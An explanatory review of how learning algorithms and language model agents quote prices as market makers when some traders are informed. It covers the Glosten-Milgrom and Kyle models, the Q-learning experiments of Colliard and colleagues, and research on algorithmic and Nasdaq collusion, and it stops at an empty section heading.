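# How language model trading agents behave as market makers when some traders are better informed

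## How market makers price the risk of informed trading

A market maker is a trader who continuously quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy an asset, and an ask, the price at which it will sell. The gap between the two is the spread. A market maker that bids 99 and asks 101 for a share earns 2 whenever one customer sells to it and another buys from it, and both customers can trade immediately without finding each other. Specialists on exchange floors used to do this work by hand. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), high-frequency trading firms, whose programs react within microseconds, had taken over market making on most venues.

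Until recently, market-making programs followed fixed rules that people had written. Researchers have since built simulated markets in which programs learn from their own profits and losses how to quote prices, or in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, set prices or trade. The market makers in these simulations face an old problem in the theory of market making, which is what to charge when some customers know more than they do. In theory, a market maker should charge a price at which it just breaks even, and experimenters can compare any program's prices with that benchmark.

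### Inventory and adverse selection

A market maker does not choose when customers come or whether they buy or sell. If sellers outnumber buyers for an hour, it ends up with a large position, called its inventory. It then loses money if the price falls, no matter who the sellers were. For example, it loses 5,000 on 1,000 shares when the price drops by 5. The usual remedy is skew, quoting closer to the market price on one side than the other. A market maker with too many shares lowers its ask to attract buyers and lowers its bid to discourage more sellers.

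Some market-making programs set prices from their inventory alone. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) describes the best known, which the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets, where contracts pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Hanson's program starts at a price of 0.50 and computes every later price from the net number of contracts it has sold and a single setting, b. With b at 100, net sales of 50 contracts raise the price to about 0.62, and the program can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69. The program does not estimate what its customers might know, and it typically runs at a loss, which the market's operator accepts as a subsidy.

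Adverse selection is the loss that comes from trading mostly when the other side knows the price is wrong. An informed trader knows something about the asset's value that the market maker does not, and so buys only when the ask is too low and sells only when the bid is too high. A noise trader buys or sells for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. Gains and losses on inventory tend to cancel over time if the price is as likely to rise as to fall, but losses to informed traders do not, because the market maker loses on every one of those trades. It can recover these losses only from noise traders. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement that a market maker must gain more from customers trading for liquidity than it loses to those trading on information in order to survive, and that a wider spread increases the gains and reduces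 the losses.

Spreads in real markets compensate market makers for several things. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, used transaction prices of New York Stock Exchange shares from 1981 to 1983 to divide the spread into a part due to informed trading and a part that combines inventory costs, clearing costs and the market maker's monopoly power. An experimenter who builds the market can separate out the informed-trading part more cleanly, because she decides how many informed traders there are and can set the other costs to zero.

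### The Glosten-Milgrom model

Most experiments with learning market makers start from the model of informed trading in Glosten and Milgrom (1985), *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. The model assumes that the market maker has no running costs, is risk-neutral and can hold unlimited inventory, and that competition keeps its expected profit at zero. Earlier work had explained the spread by the cost of managing inventory. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a spread appears even without that cost, purely because some customers may be informed.

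In the model, the market maker posts a bid and an ask for one unit, and traders arrive one at a time. Each trader sees the quotes and buys, sells or leaves. The market maker cannot tell which kind of trader it is facing, but it sees what the trader did and may revise its quotes before the next one arrives.

Round numbers make the logic easy to follow. Let the asset be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A share m of traders is informed and knows which; the rest buy or sell at random, half and half. Take m = 0.2 and imagine 100 separate occasions on which the first trader arrives. Twenty of these traders are informed, and on average ten of them find that the value is 100 and buy, while ten find that it is 0 and sell. Of the 80 noise traders, 40 buy and 40 sell. That makes 50 buyers. The value is 100 for all ten informed buyers and for half of the 40 noise buyers, so for 30 of the 50.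 An asset that somebody has just bought is therefore worth 60 on average, even though an asset picked blindly is worth 50. The market maker should ask 60, and by the same reasoning it should bid 40. For any m the formulas are:

ask = 50(1 + m), bid = 50(1 − m).

The market maker breaks even at these quotes. Each of the ten informed buyers pays 60 for something worth 100, so the market maker loses 40 on each trade, or 400 in total. Each of the 40 noise buyers pays 60 for something worth 50 on average, so the market maker gains an average of 10 on each trade, which also totals 400. The same calculation applies to sellers.

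The competitive price here is 60, the quote at which a market maker breaks even on average, given the informed traders it faces. If one market maker asked 63, a rival could ask 62, win every buyer and still make money. No market maker can ask 58 for long, because its losses to informed traders would exceed its gains from everyone else. Two market makers are enough to drive the price to 60, and in theory adding more does not change it.

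The ask already accounts for what a purchase would reveal about the value. Before anyone trades, the market maker estimates the value at 50. If the trader buys, the estimate rises to 60, which is the price the trader just paid, so the market maker has no reason to regret the sale. It now believes the value is 100 with probability 0.6, and it sets its next quotes the same way. Another purchase would have probability 0.6 if the value is 100 and 0.4 if it is 0, so a second buy would raise the probability of the high value to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.692. The next ask is therefore about 69.2. The next bid is 50, because a trader's sale would cancel the evidence from the first purchase and return the estimate to where it started.

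In terms of odds, each buy multiplies the odds on the high value by (1 + m)/(1 − m), here 1.5, and each sale divides them by the same number. Touzo, Marsili and Zagier (2020), in *Information thermodynamics of financial markets*, write out the resulting quotes for any run of trades; only the surplus of buys over sales matters, and the order in which they came does not. With m = 0.2 the quotes move like this:

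| Trades so far | Estimated value | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| One buy | 60.0 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 19.2 |
| Two buys | 69.2 | 60.0 | 77.1 | 17.1 |
| Three buys | 77.1 | 69.2 | 83.5 | 14.3 |
| Five buys | 88.4 | 83.5 | 91.9 | 8.4 |

The spread narrows as orders reveal what the informed traders know, and in the long run both quotes converge on the true value. A market with more informed traders therefore starts with a wider spread but can end with a narrower one. If m is 0.4, the opening quotes are 30 and 70, twice as far apart as before, yet after three buys in a row the spread is about 12.3, less than the 14.3 in the table. According to Glosten and Milgrom, when m is small, doubling the informed share roughly doubles the spread at any given belief, and prices reveal nearly everything after a quarter as many trades. An experimenter who reports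 only the average spread over a session can miss both the wider start and the faster narrowing. A market maker that understands its situation widens its spread when it has reason to suspect informed trading, then moves both quotes in the direction of the orders.

Glosten and Milgrom also showed that the spread at a given moment is wider when more traders are informed, when their information is better, and when noise traders are more willing to walk away from a bad price, since the market maker relies on noise traders to cover its losses to informed ones. In the worked example, noise traders never walk away, so some break-even quote always exists. If they can walk away, the market may shut. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's numerical cases, an informed share of 0.3 can leave no ask at which the market maker breaks even. A market that has closed in this way stays closed, because without trades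 no information comes out.

The calculation uses information that a program in a real market would not have. The Glosten-Milgrom market maker knows m, the asset's possible values and their probabilities, and it updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Even with this information, such a market maker can adapt poorly. Brahma and colleagues tested a program of this type in simulation and found that it settled quickly on the right price after one jump in the asset's value but followed a later jump very slowly, because it had become so certain of the value that new orders barely changed its estimate. They also noted that quotes let a market maker both earn money and gather information, and that it can do neither if its spread is so wide that nobody trades.

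### Profit, markup and realised spread

Experimenters need to know how far a program is from the competitive price, and in the worked example that takes one line. Suppose a lone market maker quotes 50 + h and 50 − h, so that h is half the spread. With probability 1 − m the arriving trader is a noise trader and the market maker earns h on average. With probability m the trader is informed and the market maker loses 50 − h. Expected profit per arriving trader is then

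(1 − m)h − m(50 − h) = h − 50m.

At m = 0.2, the profit per trader is h − 10, where h is the half-spread. A half-spread of 10 breaks even, 15 earns 5 per trader, and 8 loses 2. The markup is the difference between the quoted price and the competitive price, and here it equals the profit per trader. For example, an ask of 65 has a markup of 5 over the competitive price of 60.

The formula also shows why the width of a spread means little on its own. A half-spread of 15 is generous to customers if m is 0.4, since the market maker loses an average of 5 on each of them, but expensive if m is 0.1. If noise traders accept any price, profit keeps rising as the spread widens, so a market maker without rivals does best to quote just inside 0 and 100. The experiments avoid this by letting customers refuse. In the market that Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) built for the learning market makers in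 *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, each client values the asset at its true payoff plus a private amount that may be positive or negative, and buys only if the best ask is below that sum. Every client is thus partly informed and partly a noise trader. The competitive price is still the asset's average worth given that the client buys, but it has no simple formula because raising the ask changes who buys. Colliard and colleagues also ran a version in which the client's decision is unrelated to the payoff but the chance of a purchase at each price stays the same. The competitive spread is then zero, so any spread the programs charge is markup.

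Nobody observes the competitive price in real trading, so analysts look at what happened after the trade. The realised spread is what the market maker keeps once the price has moved in response to the trade. In the example, a market maker that sells at 60 seems to earn 10 over the starting estimate of 50, but the purchase raises the estimate to 60, so the realised spread at the competitive price is zero. Had the market maker sold at 65, it would have kept the markup of 5. For reporting, US securities regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, define the realised spread on a buy order as double the gap between the trade price and the midpoint of the best bid and best ask a set interval later. Doubling converts half a spread into a whole one. The midpoint only roughly matches the asset's estimated value. In the table, the midpoint after one buy is 59.6 and the estimate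 is 60, so the regulatory measure would show a realised spread of 0.8 for a market maker that is only breaking even.

Past prices can also help identify the cause of a spread. Glosten and Milgrom showed that if informed trading is the only cause, one price change does not help predict the next. A spread that covers costs or monopoly profit makes prices bounce between bid and ask, so rises tend to follow falls.

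### The Kyle model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied the same problem from the informed trader's side and allowed orders of any size instead of single units. An informed trader who knows the asset's value and a group of noise traders submit their orders together, and the market maker sees only the total, y. It sets the price at its prior estimate plus lambda times y, where lambda measures how far one unit of net buying moves the price. If the asset's value has a standard deviation of 10 around the estimate, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 100 shares around zero, the break-even lambda is half of 10/100, or 0.05. An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth 10 more than the estimate then maximizes expected profit by buying 100 shares, which raises the price by 5 on average and earns 5 a share, or 500 in total. Buying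 150 shares would earn only 375, and buying 200 would raise the price to the true value and earn nothing. Informed traders therefore limit their orders, and in a single round of trading only half of their information is reflected in the price. More noise trading makes informed buying harder to detect, so lambda is smaller and an informed trader can buy more. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons*, estimated lambda month by month for US shares from 2020 to 2025.

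Experiments based on the Glosten-Milgrom model usually make the learning program the market maker, while those based on the Kyle model usually make it an informed trader and use a formula to set the market maker's prices. When the program is the informed trader, the results show what order flow (the stream of buy and sell orders) a market maker might face from such programs, but they are not evidence of how the programs would quote prices as market makers.

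### Programs that learn to quote

Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that the computer scientist Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible action. Colliard and colleagues used a version of this method for a market maker.

1. List the permitted prices and give each a starting estimate of its profit, chosen at random.
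2. When a customer arrives, quote the price with the highest estimate; now and then, quote a random price instead, so as to find out how it does.
3. Observe the profit or loss on that customer.
4. Replace the estimate for the quoted price with a weighted average of the old estimate and the new profit, leave all the other estimates alone, and go back to the second step.

Suppose the program in the worked example asks 65, correctly estimates that this price earns an average profit of 5 per buyer, and gives each new result a weight of one tenth. A customer buys and the asset turns out to be worth 100, so the program loses 35. Its estimate falls to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 35 = 1. If the asset had been worth 0, the profit of 65 would have raised the estimate to 11. Because one customer can move a correct estimate this far in either direction, the program needs many customers to tell a good price from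 a slightly better one. Colliard and colleagues gave theirs a million customers and made the random trials rarer over time.

This procedure does not represent informed traders, probabilities or value. If low asks keep losing money to informed buyers, the program's estimates for those asks fall and it gradually moves to higher ones. It can end up with a sensible-looking spread, but its method has little in common with the reasoning of the Glosten-Milgrom market maker.

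A fuller version of the method keeps a separate set of estimates for each recent history of prices, and counts later profits as well as the current one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for programs that sell goods. Because these programs keep a memory of past prices, they can change their price in response to a rival undercutting them, whereas the market makers of Colliard and colleagues cannot, since each has only a single list of estimates.

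Language models start differently because they have been trained on a great deal of text before they see any market prices. A prompted agent is a language model that receives only instructions. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) describes a typical one in a market for goods, where four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, set prices in two pairs. Each copy sees its last 30 rounds (its price, the rival's price, the quantity it sold and its profit). It is told that the goal is long-run profit and which way demand moves, and it chooses one of 33 permitted prices. The model itself does not change, so it retains what it learns from the market only while the relevant rounds remain in that history. The experimenters had to add randomness to the answers because all four copies otherwise played identically, which suggests that copies of one model may not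 behave like independent competitors.

A trained agent is a language model further trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the market itself. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained several small models this way. They ran eight parallel sessions with the same random events, compared the profit that followed each action with the average across the eight, and adjusted the model to make actions with better results more likely. In some runs they counted only the current period's profit, and in others they included profit from later periods. Only the second method can teach a model to start a price war, because a price war lowers profit now and raises it, if at all, later. Their models set prices for goods and traded as informed traders in a Kyle market, but none acted as the market maker.

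### When high prices are collusion

If two market makers both keep their spreads above the competitive level, they may be colluding. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because undercutting would be punished. Lawyers worry about the lack of an agreement because competition law is mostly aimed at agreements, while economists care more about the punishment. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Following the economist Joseph Harrington, they also require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it in each firm's interest to keep its price high.

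The profit formula shows how such a scheme can make undercutting unprofitable. Let m be 0.2 again, and let two market makers both quote a half-spread of 20. Together they earn 10 per arriving trader, or 5 each. If one of them cuts to 19, it takes every trader and earns 9 on each. If the other never responds, the cut brings in an extra 4 per trader from then on, and keeping the spread at 20 was a mistake. But if the other responds after one trader by quoting the competitive half-spread of 10 for a while, the one that cut earns nothing during that time. It loses the 5 per trader it would have earned at 20, so one trader at the competitive spread is enough to wipe out the gain of 4. A milder response can also work. If the other only matches the cut, each earns 4.5 per trader instead of 5, and the gain is gone after eight more traders.

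High prices count as collusion only if there is enforcement, meaning that a rival responds to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Enforcement does not require intent. Tran and Yu count even a rule that copies the rival's last price, provided that it makes undercutting unprofitable. They test for this by forcing one agent to undercut in a copy of the market and observing how the other responds. Without such a test, high prices are easily mistaken for collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an early experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted output and so kept prices up. Programs with no memory, which could not punish anyone, restricted output even more. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs failed to learn the best strategy, which the literature calls "collusion by mistake".

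Informed traders can collude too, by trading less. In the Kyle market that Tran and Yu used, with noise trading and the spread of possible values both set to one, a lone informed trader orders 1 unit for each unit by which the asset is mispriced. Two competing traders order about 0.71 each. As a cartel, they would order 0.53 each, move the price less and earn an eighth more than they do as competitors. By the same definition as before, they are a cartel only if, when one trades harder, the other responds in a way that makes this unprofitable.

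Results from markets for goods apply only partly to market making. The sellers in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues pay the same cost for every unit and face demand with no randomness, so a program that tries a lower price can see its effect fairly clearly. A market maker learns what a sale cost only afterwards, and the cost is highest when the buyer was informed. Luck on a single trade can therefore make a good price cut look bad or a reckless quote look good.

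Researchers who have watched these programs trade draw four conclusions. Colliard and colleagues attribute wide spreads to a learning error, because programs that learn from noisy profits stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Others believe that the algorithms collude, and *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022) reports tacit collusion among market-making algorithms. A third view is that language models recognise the signs of informed trading well enough but respond poorly when they set a price or place an order. The last view is that AI traders make liquidity fragile, so that quotes which look plentiful on a calm day vanish under stress, much as they did in the Flash Crash of May 2010. According to Aldridge, high-frequency firms amplified that fall in US share prices but did not start it.

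## The case that wide spreads are a learning error

Two market-making programs may keep their spreads wide because neither has learned that a narrower spread would earn it more. Colliard and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a 2026 *Review of Financial Studies* paper. Their results bear directly on market making because the programs are market makers and their customers' orders partly reflect the asset's value. But the results apply only in part to language models, because the programs start with no knowledge of markets.

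### The experiment

In the draft of March 2025, two Q-learning programs sell an asset that is equally likely to pay 0 or 4. Clients arrive one at a time, and each values the asset at its payoff plus a private amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. Clients never sell, so the programs quote only an ask, and half the spread is the distance between the ask and the average payoff of 2.

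The competitive ask is 2.68. At that price a client buys about 60% of the time when the asset is worth 4 and 30% of the time when it is worth 0, so the units clients buy are worth 2.68 on average.

Each program chooses among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9 in steps of 0.1. It receives only its own profit as feedback, with no information about how the asset's value varies, what clients want or how many rivals it has. Its starting estimates of the profit from each price are high, between 3 and 6, so it tries every price repeatedly before settling on one. Each new result has a weight of 0.01 in the updated estimate. The chance that the program picks a price at random starts near 1 and falls to about 20% after 20,000 clients and 0.03% after 100,000. A run of a million clients therefore includes about 12,500 random choices, or about 90 for each price. Luck can lead identical programs to different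 prices, so every setting was run 1,000 times.

The programs cannot collude, because they keep no record of past prices and so cannot punish undercutting. Colliard and colleagues add that if the programs also counted future profits but still could not observe the past, they would learn more slowly and end at higher prices but otherwise behave the same. In an early version of the study, they also found that a program with no rival charged less than the price that would have maximized its profit. Poor learning can explain this result because it can make prices too low as well as too high, while collusion can only explain prices that are too high.

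### What the programs charge

The average ask fell during roughly the first 20,000 clients and then levelled off at 4.97. The most common final ask was 4.60, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.73. In all 1,000 runs, the two programs ended on the same price, which was above the competitive one. The steps between permitted prices explain little of this, because if both programs knew the market, the steps could keep the ask no higher than 2.8.

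In a second version, two clients arrive before the asset pays off, so a market maker can learn from the first client's decision. The table gives the average asks in both versions. The competitive prices in the two-client rows take into account that prices move in steps of 0.1.

| Situation | Competitive ask | Programs' average ask | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 2.68 | 4.97 | 2.29 |
| First of two clients | 2.80 | 4.80 | 2.00 |
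| Second client, after the first bought | 3.40 | 5.80 | 2.40 |

The programs get some things right. They cover the cost of informed trading in every setting tested, and they quote higher asks when the client's decision depends on the payoff than when it does not. They also raise the ask after a purchase, as Glosten and Milgrom's market maker would, although nobody programmed them to update beliefs.

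The programs' mistakes follow a pattern that the theory does not predict. The markup is larger when there is no adverse selection, even though the competitive ask is then the average payoff of 2. It also grows when clients' private amounts vary more, although a purchase then reveals less about the payoff and the competitive spread should narrow. *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*, an earlier set of slides by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2024), puts the competitive half-spread at 1.24 when the private amounts have a standard deviation of 3 and at 0.47 when it is 7, but the programs' spread widens over that range. Their spread also widens with the asset's volatility, with or without informed trading.

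### Why undercutting is hard to learn

Suppose both programs ask 5. They share the clients, and each earns an average of 0.30 per client. If one program asked 4.9 instead, it would win every buyer and average 0.59, nearly twice as much. But its profit would vary widely from client to client. It would earn nothing from the roughly 70% of clients who don't buy, 0.9 from the 21% who buy a unit worth 4, and 4.9 from the 8% who buy a worthless one. The standard deviation of the profit is about 1.34, more than twice the average.

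*Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) uses an example with four clients to show how such luck misleads a program. A rival always asks 3.1, and the program can ask 3.1 or 3. Asking 3 is better, earning an average of 0.12 per client, compared with 0.075 for asking 3.1. The program starts with estimates of each price's profit near zero. It gives each new result a weight of one half, a value chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

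1. It tries 3 and sells a unit that turns out to be worthless. Its estimate for 3 rises to 1.5.
2. It tries 3.1 and has the same luck. Its estimate for 3.1 rises to 1.55.
3. It tries 3 again and sells a unit worth 4. The loss of 1 pulls the estimate for 3 down to 0.25.
4. It now prefers 3.1, but the client does not buy. The estimate for 3.1 halves to about 0.78.

After four clients, the program ranks the worse price well above the better one, and the chance that it will try a price at random, which might correct the error, has already fallen from 90% to 67%.

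With enough trials the luck would average out, but the number of trials needed rises steeply as prices fall. The next table applies Colliard and colleagues' profit formula to lower prices. Its last column gives the number of clients a program would have to serve at each of the two prices before the average gain was twice its standard error (the typical size of an error due to luck).

| Both programs ask | Average gain per client from asking 0.1 less | Clients needed at each price |
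|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.29 | 110 |
| 4.0 | 0.19 | 210 |
| 3.5 | 0.11 | 570 |
| 3.0 | 0.02 | 14,000 |

At high prices, the gain from undercutting is easy to detect, and the programs undercut each other. Near the competitive price, the gain is almost zero, while the profit on a single client is about as noisy as before. A program keeps serving clients at the price it currently ranks highest, but it tries each abandoned price only at random, about 90 times in a whole run. By the time prices are low enough that the programs would need thousands of trials, the random trials have almost stopped. According to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, a summary of the published study, the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete better.

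Two features of the experiment make learning harder than the table suggests. The weight of 0.01 never changes, so the estimate for each price depends mostly on the last few hundred clients at that price, and more experience does not make it more exact. Colliard and colleagues prove that the estimates never settle on fixed values. The rival is also changing its own price, so what a program learned about undercutting an ask of 6 is little help when the ask is 5. To measure this effect, they fixed one market maker's price at 5. The other learned to undercut it, and its average price reached 4.9 after about 46,000 clients.

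The same reasoning is meant to explain why adverse selection makes the programs more competitive. When a program asks 4.9 against a rival's 5, about 30% of clients buy, informed or not. The windfall of 4.9 comes from half of the sales to uninformed clients but only about 28% of the sales to informed ones, who are less likely to buy a worthless asset. Fewer windfalls make the profit less noisy, lowering its variance from about 2.9 to 1.8.

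This part of the explanation is less secure. Without adverse selection, the average gain from undercutting is also larger (0.42 instead of 0.29), which should make it easier to discover. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge this and infer from their simulations that the noise matters more. But the gain divided by its standard deviation is 0.22 without adverse selection and 0.19 with it, so by that measure the programs should compete slightly better when nobody is informed, when in fact they compete worse. The larger markup without adverse selection is a solid experimental result, but the signal-to-noise ratio does not fully explain it.

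### Further predictions

The learning account implies several patterns that ordinary price competition does not, and Colliard and colleagues tested them in the same market.

Spreads narrow gradually as more market makers compete, although in theory two are enough for a competitive price. If five programs share the clients at 5, each earns 0.12, compared with 0.30 when two share them. An undercutter still earns 0.59, so the advantage of undercutting is clearer with five. The authors found that spreads kept narrowing as they raised the number of programs from two to ten. Brogaard and Garriott, whom they cite, had found that spreads on Canadian shares also narrowed gradually as high-frequency market makers entered.

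A smaller tick, the minimum step between prices, can widen spreads. US regulators recently halved the tick for some shares to half a cent to increase competition, and a smaller tick does make undercutting cheaper. But it also gives the program more prices to try, so each price gets fewer random trials. With a tick of 1, there are 13 prices and each gets about 960 trials, while with a tick of 0.1, there are 139 prices and each gets 90. Spreads widened as the tick fell from 1 to 0.1, then narrowed a little as it fell to 0.01. When the programs explored more at smaller ticks, so that every price got the same number of trials, a smaller tick always narrowed the spread. A smaller tick therefore widens spreads only if owners leave their programs' settings unchanged.

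Spreads also react unevenly to shocks. After a million clients, the researchers widened the gap between the two possible payoffs from 4 to 7 for the next 1,000 clients, which makes informed trading costlier for the market maker. The average half-spread rose from about 3 to nearly 4 within a few hundred clients and fell only gradually afterwards. When they narrowed the gap to 1 instead, the spread did not move. By then the programs had stopped exploring but were still updating the profit estimate for the price in use. Lower profits reduce that estimate until a higher price looks better, and after 100 clients, 63% of the estimate reflects the new conditions. Higher profits raise the estimate, so the program keeps its current price and does not learn that it could charge less. The programs could have avoided losses without widening their spreads. If the average payoff stays at 2, the competitive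 half-spread at a gap of 7 is about 2.3, below the old average of about 3.

In the two-client version, the asks quoted to the second client show another such pattern. A purchase by the first client should raise the ask by 0.6, but the programs raised it by 1. When the first client did not buy, the ask should have fallen clearly, but it barely moved. As a result, the second client paid more than the first on average, although competitive prices would fall as the market maker learned. The programs keep separate estimates for each possible outcome with the first client, including which program made the sale. At an ask of 4.80, only about 30% of first clients buy, so the programs have the least practice in the situations that follow a purchase. In real data, such an overreaction would make prices partly reverse after a trade, which analysts usually attribute to inventory or processing costs.

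### Would owners let their programs explore more?

If too little exploration causes the markup, a firm that owns such a program could set it to explore for longer, then undercut its rival and take all the clients. The markup would then last only until a firm made this change.

Colliard and colleagues answer that more exploration is not profitable for the owner. Exploring costs money because the program keeps quoting bad prices, and the benefits are short-lived because a rival that loses all its clients soon tries lower prices too. To test this, they let each owner choose among nine combinations of settings, made from three weights for new results and three speeds at which exploration fades. One owner then tried each alternative while the other kept the original settings. Changing the weight clearly lowered profit. Changing the speed made so little difference that even after 1,000 trial runs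 the owner had no good statistical reason to switch. In their 2025 slides, Colliard and colleagues also suggest that slow learning may be more profitable, as a way of committing to high prices.

The paper's tables weaken this reply somewhat. Of the 81 possible pairs of settings, five were stable, meaning that neither owner had a clear reason to change. In one of those five, both programs explored 16 times as much as in the main experiment, and the average ask was 4.11 instead of about 5. Owners who started with those settings would have had no clear reason to leave them either, so the test explains why a high markup can persist once it exists, but not why owners would choose the settings that produce the highest one. Still, 4.11 is far above 2.68, and no pair of settings brought the average ask below 3.86.

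Yang (2025), in *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”*, raised the more basic objection that nobody would use these programs. In the study's contests between people and programs, the person always wins because she knows the market. Yang argued that Colliard and colleagues need to explain why an owner would choose Q-learning before they can say anything about welfare or regulation. He also pointed out that the method can get stuck on a price that is only better than its neighbours, and that somebody has to choose the list of permitted prices. Colliard and colleagues picked a list they knew contained the competitive price, which an owner who knew nothing of the market could not do.

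They answer the first point by arguing that real owners are as ignorant as the programs, so trial and error is the best they can do. They also show that a better-informed competitor need not help clients. In a simplified market with whole-number prices from 2 to 8 and a competitive price of 3, two programs settled on 4. A fully informed person who always undercut the program earned about 0.5 per client. She earned 0.76 when she instead let the program make an occasional sale at 8, which kept its price at 8 while she charged the monopoly price of 7. Clients were then much worse off than with two programs.

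### Programs that learn more from each trade

*Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) studies nearly the same question but places the error elsewhere. Its two programs quote both a bid and an ask for an asset worth 98 or 102, and 30% of traders are informed. The competitive ask is 100.6. With a weight of 0.1 on new results, the programs ended with a best ask of exactly 102 in 964 of 1,000 runs and above 102 in the rest. A market maker can never lose on a sale at 102, but informed traders don't buy at that price. Trade continues only because the noise traders in this market accept any price.

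Guarino and colleagues prove that a program with a fixed weight and no exploration must end up at an ask of 102 or more. Any lower ask sometimes loses money, and eventually a run of losses makes its estimate negative. The program then drops that ask for good, because the estimate for an ask of 102 or more is never negative. If the estimate for an ask of 101 is 0.2, it takes two losses in a row to make it negative at a weight of 0.1, and 19 at a weight of 0.01. One of their programs failed to undercut a market maker that always asked 101, and stopped trading.

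In the market Colliard and colleagues studied, the highest payoff is 4, so a program that asks 4 or more cannot lose money there either. Their programs' average ask is 4.97, or between 4.00 and 4.34 when both programs give new results a weight of 0.1. Avoiding losses may thus explain much of the markup, alongside the fading of exploration. Both explanations involve learning errors rather than collusion, but they suggest different remedies. Colliard and colleagues report much more competitive prices when their programs never stop exploring and always choose at least 5% of quotes at random. But in that test they also replaced the fixed weight with a plain average of all past profits. Guarino and colleagues kept the fixed weight, and exploring 5% of the time lowered the average ask only from 102 to 101.94. Even exploring 50% of the time lowered it only to 100.92.

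A small amount of market knowledge worked far better. A client who buys at 101 would also have bought at 100.9, so after a single sale a program can update its estimates for all the lower asks without having to try them. If it also sees the best quotes in the market, it can learn from its rival's sales what undercutting would have earned. Guarino and colleagues gave their programs this rule, and the average ask ended at about 100.7, the top of the competitive range given the tick size.

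Other learning rules can also lead to competitive quotes. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study market makers whose algorithms adjust until no systematic switch from one quote to another would have improved their past results. They prove that, under a condition on how the asset's value varies, these market makers' average quotes approach break-even levels as the tick size shrinks. The setting is unusual because all traders are fully informed and always trade, but the market makers start out knowing as little about the asset's value as those in Colliard and colleagues' study. High markups therefore result from particular algorithms, and informed trading does not by itself prevent market makers from learning to quote competitively.

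### What carries over to language models

A prompted agent does not keep a table of estimates, and it sees far too few trades to fill one. In the market of Colliard and colleagues, a market maker would need about 110 clients at each price to tell from its own profits whether undercutting an ask of 5 is profitable, so one shown only its last 30 rounds, as the Qwen agents were, could not tell. A prompted agent's decisions about undercutting must therefore come mainly from its training text, its instructions or its reasoning. It may well infer that a buyer at 5 would also have bought at 4.9, an inference that brought the programs of Guarino and colleagues close to the competitive price. If it still quotes a wide spread, fading exploration cannot be the reason. It could, however, make a cruder version of the same mistake by giving too much weight to a few lucky or unlucky trades.

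A trained agent is closer to the Q-learning case because its rewards are the same noisy profits. But Tran and Yu's training method removes much of the noise by comparing parallel sessions with identical random events. If a market maker could compare asks of 5 and 4.9 on the same clients, it would need about 22 clients instead of 110 at each price. At an ask of 3 it would still need about 2,900, so the final cuts towards the competitive price would remain hard to learn.

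The more specific predictions depend on how Q-learning stores what it has learned. A finer tick slows a Q-learning program because it treats 4.90 and 4.91 as unrelated options and has to test both. A language model that treats them as nearly the same price would not have this problem. Q-learning also reacts to shocks by widening its spread faster than it narrows it, because it updates only the price in use. A prompted agent that works out each quote afresh has no built-in reason to do this.

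## The case that trading algorithms collude

Wide spreads can also last because rivals punish undercutting. Colliard and colleagues' programs could not learn to punish it because they had no memory, but programs that remember past prices might. Human market makers seem to have kept spreads wide together this way.

### The Nasdaq precedent

In the early 1990s, US shares usually traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq market makers avoided odd eighths (prices ending in 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5 cents) in 70 of 100 actively traded shares. A market maker that uses only even eighths cannot quote a spread below 25 cents.

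According to Han (2021), *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on 27 May several market makers suddenly began to use odd eighths more often. Investors sued, and in December 1997 brokerage firms agreed to pay about $900 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

Market makers should have had a strong incentive to undercut each other. Suppose ten of them share the customers equally at a spread of 25 cents. One that narrows its spread to 12.5 cents earns half as much per share but wins every customer, so it makes five times as much in total. Christie and Schultz later cited a *Los Angeles Times* report of overt harassment of market makers who narrowed the spread. Such harassment would help enforce the wide spread if it made narrower quotes unprofitable.

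Investigators usually look for communication between firms, but programs that learn from prices alone don't communicate. Han adds that such programs get plenty of practice in securities markets, where they can get through millions of rounds quickly. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues needed millions of rounds to reach high prices, which is unrealistic for online shops that change prices every few days.

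### Market makers that learn to quote wide spreads

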